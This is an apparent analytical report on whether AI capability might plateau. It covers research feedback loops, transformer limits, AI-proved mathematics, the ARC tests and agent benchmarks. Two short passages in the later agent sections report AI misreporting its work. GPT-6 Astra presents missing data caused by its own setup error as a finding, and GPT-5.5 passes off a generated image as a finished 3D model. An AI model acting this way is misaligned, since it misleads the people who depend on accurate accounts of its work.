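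Outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate the strength of the loop. Mowshowitz, who reads the findings as a warning that self-improving AI may be close, also regrets the cuts.

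### Other explanations for the speed-up

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which had sped up OpenAI's progress earlier. The sizes of the speed-ups fit this explanation. Ho and colleagues found that the best score across the field began to rise 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024, around the time reasoning models were in development, and METR's figure for Anthropic is 1.9. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. If so, Anthropic's progress need not speed up again.

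The timing is a problem for this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, although it may have scaled up reinforcement learning only later. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the larger cause. But METR accepts that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, so the two accounts partly overlap.

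A second alternative is that progress jumped once. Todd points out that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model and a gain that Anthropic could not repeat every few months. The public models alone fit the old trend with a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they keep improving too fast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep also fits well. Hiring may explain some of the steeper slope, since dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year.

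Short-lived accelerations are also easy to detect by mistake. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time. METR used a different analysis, so the 38% rate does not apply to its result, but a year of scores from one company is still a small sample.

AI probably explains some of Anthropic's speed-up, but we can't tell from public evidence whether it explains a fifth or four fifths. The share matters a great deal for predicting an intelligence explosion, but much less for predicting a plateau. Even if most of the speed-up came from a larger model or the late arrival of reinforcement learning, Anthropic's models would still be more capable than before and still improving.

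### Whether research is narrowing

If transformers are approaching their limits, the field will need different kinds of ideas, and a study of the research literature suggests that it may be getting worse at producing them. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that Lu, Bao and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers concentrate on particular keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and 1 when one keyword gets all of it, and it rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from about 40% to more than 55%.

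Lu and colleagues also treated each noun that recurs in abstracts as a possible idea and counted how many were in use. New terms multiplied at first after each of three breakthroughs: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and the rise of large language models. Researchers then converged on the successful approach, and work on others declined. The fitted curves suggest that each breakthrough makes room for more ideas but is followed by a sharper decline.

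Nouns are a poor measure of new ideas, though, because researchers can describe a new method in old words. The data also omit most unpublished work inside companies, which have produced many recent advances. A narrow field can also progress quickly for years by improving the approach it has settled on. The study gives reason to worry about what comes after the transformer, which may not matter before 2029, but it provides little evidence about how many improvements to transformers researchers will find over the next two years.

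### A loop too weak to explode

The futurist Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI contributes far too little to its own improvement for the process to run away. He estimates the strength of the feedback loop in the growth equation at 0.1 to 0.2, so it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

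METR's result conflicts with this less than it seems to. Suppose AI's help has doubled research effort, and this help built up over two years in which efficiency rose 36-fold. Efficiency then doubled about five times, and each doubling added 14% to research effort. If the help built up in only one year, each doubling added 31%. A self-sustaining loop needs 71% per doubling, so even a twofold gain implies a strength of only 0.25 to 0.5. But the loop could become stronger quite suddenly when AI can do the last steps that people still do, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back.

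The table uses the growth equation to estimate ECI points gained in the first and second years of a slowdown. Before the slowdown, ECI rises 14 points a year, with compute growing fourfold and efficiency sixfold. In the slowdown scenarios, the resources for research and training either grow 1.5-fold a year or stop growing.

| Strength of the loop | Resources grow 1.5-fold a year | Resources stop growing |
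|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 7.5, then 5.6 | 5.0, then 2.6 |
| 0.2 (top of Naam's range) | 7.9, then 6.2 | 5.3, then 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.8, then 7.8 | 6.0, then 3.9 |
| 1 (self-sustaining) | 11.5, then 16.4 | 7.9, then 7.9 |

These figures depend on uncertain inputs, especially the sixfold rate, and are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting scores. A self-sustaining loop keeps progress constant on a fixed budget, so any growth in resources speeds it up. If AI gave no help and resources grew 1.5-fold, progress would eventually slow to the 4.1 points a year that Whitfill and colleagues' result implies. That would take years, because ideas become harder to find only as researchers use up the easier ones, so efficiency would keep growing for a while.

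In the second year of a complete freeze, a loop at half the strength it needs to sustain itself would raise the gain from 2.6 points to 3.9. That would make the year a slowdown rather than a plateau, because the threshold is 3.5. A loop at Naam's strength would not raise the gain above the threshold. But a complete freeze is an extreme case. If companies only stopped increasing what they spend on new chips each year, their capacity would still grow about 1.5-fold a year for two years, as in the middle column. Progress would then stay well above a plateau even if AI contributed nothing to research.

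A freeze would also have to begin almost immediately to cause a plateau by the end of 2028. Only the second year of a freeze falls below the threshold in the table, so if one began in mid-2027, the first flat year would run from mid-2028 to mid-2029.

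## Whether the transformer architecture sets a ceiling

More compute, data and research would achieve little if transformers were unsuited to the abilities that AI still lacks. Several well-known critics think they are unsuited. One of their arguments rests on theorems about computation. The others concern originality, understanding of the physical world and learning efficiency, and are more about how developers train transformers than about the architecture itself.

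### A fixed number of steps

A standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers (96 in GPT-3), however hard the question. Each layer can do many operations at once, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the steps have to take place in successive layers. After the last layer, the model has to produce a token.

In the 2025 essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt uses the Collatz process to illustrate the problem. The process halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Lunt argues that a 96-layer model cannot give the answer as its next token unless it has memorised the answer.

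Complexity theorists have made this idea precise, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys their results. At realistic numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuit can be wide, and each gate can combine any number of signals.

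Finding out whether a route exists is probably outside this class. Suppose a transformer is given a list of one-way flights and asked whether a traveller can get from Lisbon to Lima. One round of work can find every pair of cities that two flights connect. A second round can join those pairs into trips of four flights, and a third into trips of eight. A trip of n flights takes about log₂(n) rounds, so some trips are too long for a transformer with a fixed number of layers to find this way. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that if standard conjectures hold, no other method would let such a transformer answer correctly for every list, even with ideal weights.

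The conjectures matter because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most experts believe it is much smaller, so this is a minor caveat.

A bigger gap in the argument is that the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that a transformer with 32 layers can solve the route problem for any network of up to 128 cities. With 80 layers, it can do so for 2.1 billion, because each doubling of the network takes only two more layers. A list of flights between 2.1 billion cities would not fit into any model's input, so on this problem an 80-layer model would reach its input limit before its depth limit. Having enough layers doesn't guarantee that training will find the method, though. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for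 Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that transformers learn a general solution to this problem only from the right data.

### What written reasoning adds, and what it costs

Without written reasoning, a transformer can do only as many steps in sequence as its depth allows. A model that writes down intermediate results runs through all its layers again for each token, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this removes the limit. With T written tokens, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In Lunt's example, the model can write 27, 82, 41, 124 and so on, and count the steps when it reaches 1.

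Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles. Even models with few layers succeeded when they wrote out their steps, but without written steps, models needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

How much a transformer gains depends on how much it writes. For an input of length n, Merrill and Sabharwal found the following, again assuming standard conjectures:

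| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but still not the route problem |
| About n | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following a system through a fixed set of states |
| About n² | The route problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |

A transformer that can write as much text as it needs can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of what computers can do. So the architecture doesn't put any computable problem permanently out of reach, but it can make solving one take a lot of computation.

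In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how little written reasoning a transformer needs to solve certain problems. One is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any digit changes the answer, so the model can't skip any. They prove that in a simplified transformer, the written reasoning for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, as it must for multiplication, finding a median and the route problem. In experiments on strings of up to 500 digits, models succeeded if they wrote down at least every third running result. At that rate, a string of 100,000 digits takes about 33,000 tokens, which cost 83 cents at $25 per million tokens, while an ordinary program does the same job for almost nothing.

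When a good algorithm exists for a problem, an agent can write and run a program that implements it, so the computation needed for written reasoning matters little. It matters more when the model has to work through a long argument without such an algorithm. Hard problems of this kind take more computation, but developers have been supplying it since 2024, and scores have kept rising.

Lunt considers written reasoning a hack, and compares it to a person who thinks for ten seconds, writes down one word, forgets everything else and starts again. This overstates the problem, because a transformer can also consult its internal results for all earlier tokens. But those results can only move up through the layers, so a conclusion from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, so a half-formed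 idea that is hard to put into words may well get lost.

### New connections

Lunt's broader argument is that language models have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly better at deep thinking. Lunt defines shallow thinking as recall and the deliberate manipulation of information, including arithmetic of any complexity. Deep thinking, in Lunt's terms, happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke, a good business idea or a scientific discovery.

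Lunt's explanation is that the networks are too wide. A very wide network can store a separate version of the same idea for each subject. It might learn the difference between correlation and causation once for psychology and again for software testing, so it has less need to form one general concept. *A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, makes the related claim that a model is competent only at problems whose solutions are in its training data and at very similar problems. On this view, models seem to generalise only because people don't know what the training data contains.

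Lunt admits that the distinction comes from intuition and experience programming with these models. It was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2025. Testing it requires problems whose answers could not have been in the training data, and several came from mathematics in autumn 2026.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards such a proof for many years, found that OpenAI's proof rests on a bizarre new kind of code, unlike the ones specialists had been using (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *Shtetl-Optimized*).

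On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It says that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute a quantity called the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof implies that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

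e^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both grow faster than any polynomial, though far more slowly than the best known method, which takes about 2ⁿ operations.

The next day, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and researchers had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A model that could only repeat expert opinion would be very unlikely to find a proof that so many experts were wrong.

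The most famous result was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Alpöge chose the initial approach, so part of the new connection came from a person, but he says Claude was far ahead by the end. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

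These results refute the claim that language models can't make new and useful connections. They also refute *A Bear Case*'s account of competence, at least in mathematics, and the essay allowed that its other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. Lunt thought step-by-step methods couldn't achieve deep thinking because the search would take exponentially long. If training can shorten the search enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, relying on shallow steps no longer limits what models can discover, even if they only tried a great many of them until a checker approved one sequence.

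### Where nothing can be checked

The proofs are weaker evidence about work that no program can check. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true, despite the proof. McBurnett also cites Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to focus less on being first to prove a result and more on digesting it, which includes replacing the first proof with the right one.

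A proof checker can't test whether an explanation is illuminating or whether a question is worth asking. It can't test the quality of jokes or business ideas either, which are two of Lunt's other examples, and language models have had no comparable success with those. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. So a narrower version of Lunt's argument is still plausible: models may be much worse at original work when they can't check whether they have succeeded.

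That still leaves a lot of room for progress. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He also answers the suspicion that AI has only been solving famous problems that happen to suit it, noting that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI.

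### Learning an unfamiliar game

In the view of AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He objects to judging it by skill itself, because enough practice or training data can produce skill at almost any familiar task. His ARC tests are designed to measure this efficiency. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

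*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the current version in March. It puts an AI in small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the AI has to explore, work out both, and plan. People can solve every game, but the best models scored under 1% at launch. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the score depends partly on how many actions an AI needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little.

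The results had changed greatly by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
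|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and 70.3% on the standard one.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect September result to the surrounding software. The software clearly matters, but it helps by letting the model keep what it has already worked out, not by teaching it anything about the games. The table fits this explanation, since extra reasoning effort helps a lot in the standard setup, where the model keeps losing its work, and makes no clear difference in the adapted one. Developers can improve memory between requests without a new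 kind of network. Models are also improving without the adapter. Mowshowitz reports in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

A better objection is that companies may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable as training data expanded to target them. A result from the open competition partly answers this objection. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system from an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. The system saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in its own files, and its weights were never trained on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Developers can still prepare a model for this style of game, but the system had to learn each game's rules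 while playing.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so within a game it learns about as efficiently as Chollet asks. It is still far less efficient than a person if you count everything it learned beforehand. The games are also small, with clear moves and a definite way to win, so they are easier to learn from than an office or a laboratory. The results refute the claim that transformers can't handle unfamiliar problems, but they don't show that AI can learn any skill a human can.

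### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that a system can't come to understand the physical world by predicting text. To act sensibly, it needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of its possible actions. Writers leave out most of what such a model requires because readers already know it, for example that a cup falls when you let go of it.

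LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data. A large language model in 2024 had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which narrows the gap to a factor of about nine. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye sees each second repeats what it saw the second before, and people blind from birth understand the physical world well.

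LeCun also thinks that predicting raw video would fail, because a model would waste capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. He proposes that models instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After training on a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence for LeCun's training method, but V-JEPA 2 is itself a transformer, and LeCun objects to training models to predict text rather than to the transformer architecture.

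Experiments on whether learning to predict produces a world model have given mixed results. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It built an internal picture of the board, and when the researchers altered this picture, its predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 67%. A transformer can therefore predict accurately using either a coherent model of the world or an inconsistent one that fails when conditions change.

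GPT-6 Astra provides some encouraging evidence. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking their state. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models of this kind for nearly a decade, calls the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

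LeCun may still be right about robots, since knowing the rules of an abstract game is little help in folding a shirt. But the main measures of AI capability include hardly any physical work, so a ceiling on physical skills could hold back household robots for years without flattening the ECI.

### Learning like a person

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deepest problem is generalisation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, only more so. This would explain how a model can do brilliantly on tests and then make silly mistakes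 in ordinary work.

Large language models learn far less efficiently than children do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and DeepSeek's training set contains roughly 250,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair because evolution also shaped the child's brain, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

Poor generalisation makes progress expensive and uneven because developers have to supply practice for each skill, but progress can continue as long as they can supply it. Models have generalised worse than people throughout the recent gains, so this weakness could cause a plateau only if it got worse or practice material ran short. Kaplan's preliminary finding that stronger base models generalise better from post-training suggests the weakness is easing.

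Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued on the same podcast in September 2025 that language models learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. In his view, a model that imitates text has no goal in the world and gets no feedback on whether its answer was right.

Sutton's argument describes pretraining well but not what developers do afterwards. In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model has a goal, makes its own attempts and learns from the results. His argument explains well why this stage has added so much. He is still right that models mostly stop learning when training ends, because their weights stay fixed in use. Files like those in Frieder's system are a partial substitute, but it is unclear whether they are enough for learning a job over months.

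### What still counts as a transformer

The leading systems already differ somewhat from the original transformer of 2017. In that design, every token could draw on all earlier ones, and every weight took part in processing each token. The open model that Frieder used has sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the earlier text, and much of its network is divided into parts called experts, only a few of which process each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) went further, replacing ordinary attention in three quarters of its layers with a recurrent method that carries a running summary from token to token. The model is also one part of a system that includes tools, files and software for managing its memory.

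Another design, the looped transformer, would address fixed depth directly by passing its input through the same block of middle layers several times, with more passes for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log n passes are enough for the route problem, fewer than the number of written steps it would take. The model could do more of its computation without writing every intermediate result as a word.

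Lunt suggests letting a model keep its full internal state from one token to the next, but doubts that the result would still be a language model. By that definition, language models could stall while AI kept improving. For most purposes, the name shouldn't matter. A looped or recurrent network trained on the same text, with the same reinforcement learning and in the same data centres, would still be part of the present wave of AI. A system that learned mainly from video or its own experience, without a large body of text, could more reasonably be called new. Even then, AI capability would plateau only if the old systems stalled for at least a year before the new one overtook them.

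### Why a ceiling could be far off

An architecture can have a ceiling without being close to it. The standard transformer has had a fixed number of layers since 2017, and large language models have always learned far less efficiently than a child. Neither fact is a reason to expect a plateau in 2027 in particular. To cause a plateau by the end of 2028, one of these weaknesses would have to become much more restrictive within about a year.

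A ceiling would also have to affect most of what people measure. Suppose transformers stopped improving at work that a program can't check, but their scores on everything else kept rising by 14 points a year. Growth in an overall measure would slow to 3.5 points a year only if uncheckable work made up three quarters of that measure. The main measures contain much less uncheckable work, so they would show a slowdown at most.

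By a rough calculation, a ceiling would cut the gain in 2028 to 3.5 ECI points only if it were within about 15 points of today's best model, or roughly one year's progress at the recent rate. This assumes that ability is now rising by 14 points a year and approaches the ceiling smoothly, with the remaining gap shrinking by the same percentage each year. If the ceiling were 50 points above today's best model, the gain in 2028 would still be about 9 points. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model is already almost halfway to the 15-point ceiling, if its lead on the company's own index carries over to the ECI.

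## What autonomous agents can do and what they lack

Even if transformers can still improve a lot, a model needs more than high test scores to do a person's job. Human jobs draw on at least six abilities: holding a goal over weeks, recovering from mistakes, learning on the job, using ordinary software, dealing with people, and moving a body. A bookkeeper who closes a company's accounts every month needs the first five to work toward the deadline for weeks, find and fix errors, learn the company's procedures, use its accounting software, and get missing receipts from colleagues. A plumber needs most of those five and the physical ability as well. Agents are already good at some of the six and poor at others, so these abilities could easily arrive years apart.

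### How errors add up

Suppose a task has t steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself t times. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
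| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. In 2023 LeCun used this reasoning against models that write one token at a time. He argued that each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, so the chance that the answer is still correct shrinks exponentially as it gets longer.

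The argument assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) spells out. Agents do correct mistakes, especially when something such as a failed test or an error message exposes them. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but later repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The length of task it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, as it would if the model made one-tenth as many errors. Repairing a mistake takes time but otherwise does no harm, though some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

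METR's results don't fit a constant rate of fatal errors either. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so at a constant rate it would complete about 9% of eight-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve implies about 26%. On short tasks it did worse than a constant rate predicts, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes instead of 44. Some short tasks are hard for a model, and some long ones are easy or allow for mistakes.

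Sinha and colleagues also tested execution on its own, with no planning or outside knowledge required. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

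The error rate rose as the task went on, so LeCun's first assumption was wrong, and the problem is worse than it implied. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with records that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the record, the worse the model did at turn 100. They attribute this to models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since a record with many errors is likely to continue with more. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

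Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four, while R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula, both erred on fewer than 0.2% of steps, so a test of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them.

A model's accuracy per step can improve more and more slowly while the length of the tasks it can complete grows exponentially. To double that length, the model has to halve its error rate per step, which means raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. Each gain is half the size of the last, so someone who looked only at short tests could wrongly conclude that progress had plateaued.

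The same arithmetic can also imply a ceiling. If unclear instructions or faulty tools cause an error in one step in a thousand and nobody corrects it, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time can't exceed 693 steps, however capable the model is. For that length to keep growing tenfold a year, the rate of uncorrected errors would have to fall by about 90% every year.

### A day at the office

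GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week comes from software tasks with one fixed goal, and office work is less orderly. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed less than 20%.

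If each day's outcome were independent and nobody corrected mistakes overnight, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time, and through a month almost never. Employers do correct mistakes overnight, so these figures understate how useful agents would be, but they are probably about right as a measure of how far agents are from holding a goal for weeks without supervision. Models' scores vary widely, which suggests that the ability is new and improving fast, since models tend to score similarly on abilities that every developer has mastered.

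### Paid work

The Center for AI Safety built the Remote Labor Index with Scale Labs to test whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Human judges compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

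When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cited Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, against 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in the first nine months and nearly fourfold in the next four, so progress on this index shows no sign of levelling off.

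Better models account for only part of this. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with the same kind of setup, and the extra $100 probably doesn't explain the whole gap between it and Fable 5.

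Projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. The reliability formula therefore predicts poorly how agents will do on these projects, since lacking a single skill can make them fail even a short one.

The agents are also bad judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its acceptance rate matched that of human graders. When it graded newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Judging a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and inspecting its shape, which agents do badly. This limits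 the reply to LeCun, because agents can't correct mistakes they don't detect.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

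In one of the failures, a research experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person might well set the limit too low, but most would notice that something was wrong with the setup when a fifth of the data was missing.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

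Fable 5.2 satisfies clients on 41% of freelance projects but satisfies Epoch AI on none of its tasks, partly because of how those tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing it as long as any tasks remain. The rate at which tasks are removed is more informative, but one removal isn't enough to estimate it.

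### Software and colleagues

Much office software has no convenient interface for programs, so an agent has to use it as a person does. The agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click, clicks, and takes another screenshot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Speed improved more than accuracy, and the added speed matters because a slow agent is hard to supervise. A failure rate above one in four is still far too high for work such as payroll.

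Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by connecting agents directly to their databases, so the agents don't have to click. That takes engineering work for each program, and many small firms will never do it.

There is little evidence on how well agents deal with people. A good employee asks for whatever the instructions left out, tells the boss when a plan won't work, and knows whose approval to get. The freelance projects come with a written brief and the client's files, so they hardly test any of this. ORGWorld tests whether agents follow an organisation's rules, but its colleagues are simulated and may be easier to deal with than real ones.

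Colleagues also need to trust an agent's account of what it did. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

Even rare cheating adds up, as errors do. If an agent cheated on 1% of its tasks, it would have a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. An employer who can't tell which tasks it cheated on has to check all 100, which removes much of the saving.

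### Moving a body

Language models looked weakest at controlling robots, but they have improved fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot-control benchmarks into an index that rates each system by its odds of beating π0, an older robot model. The leading system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

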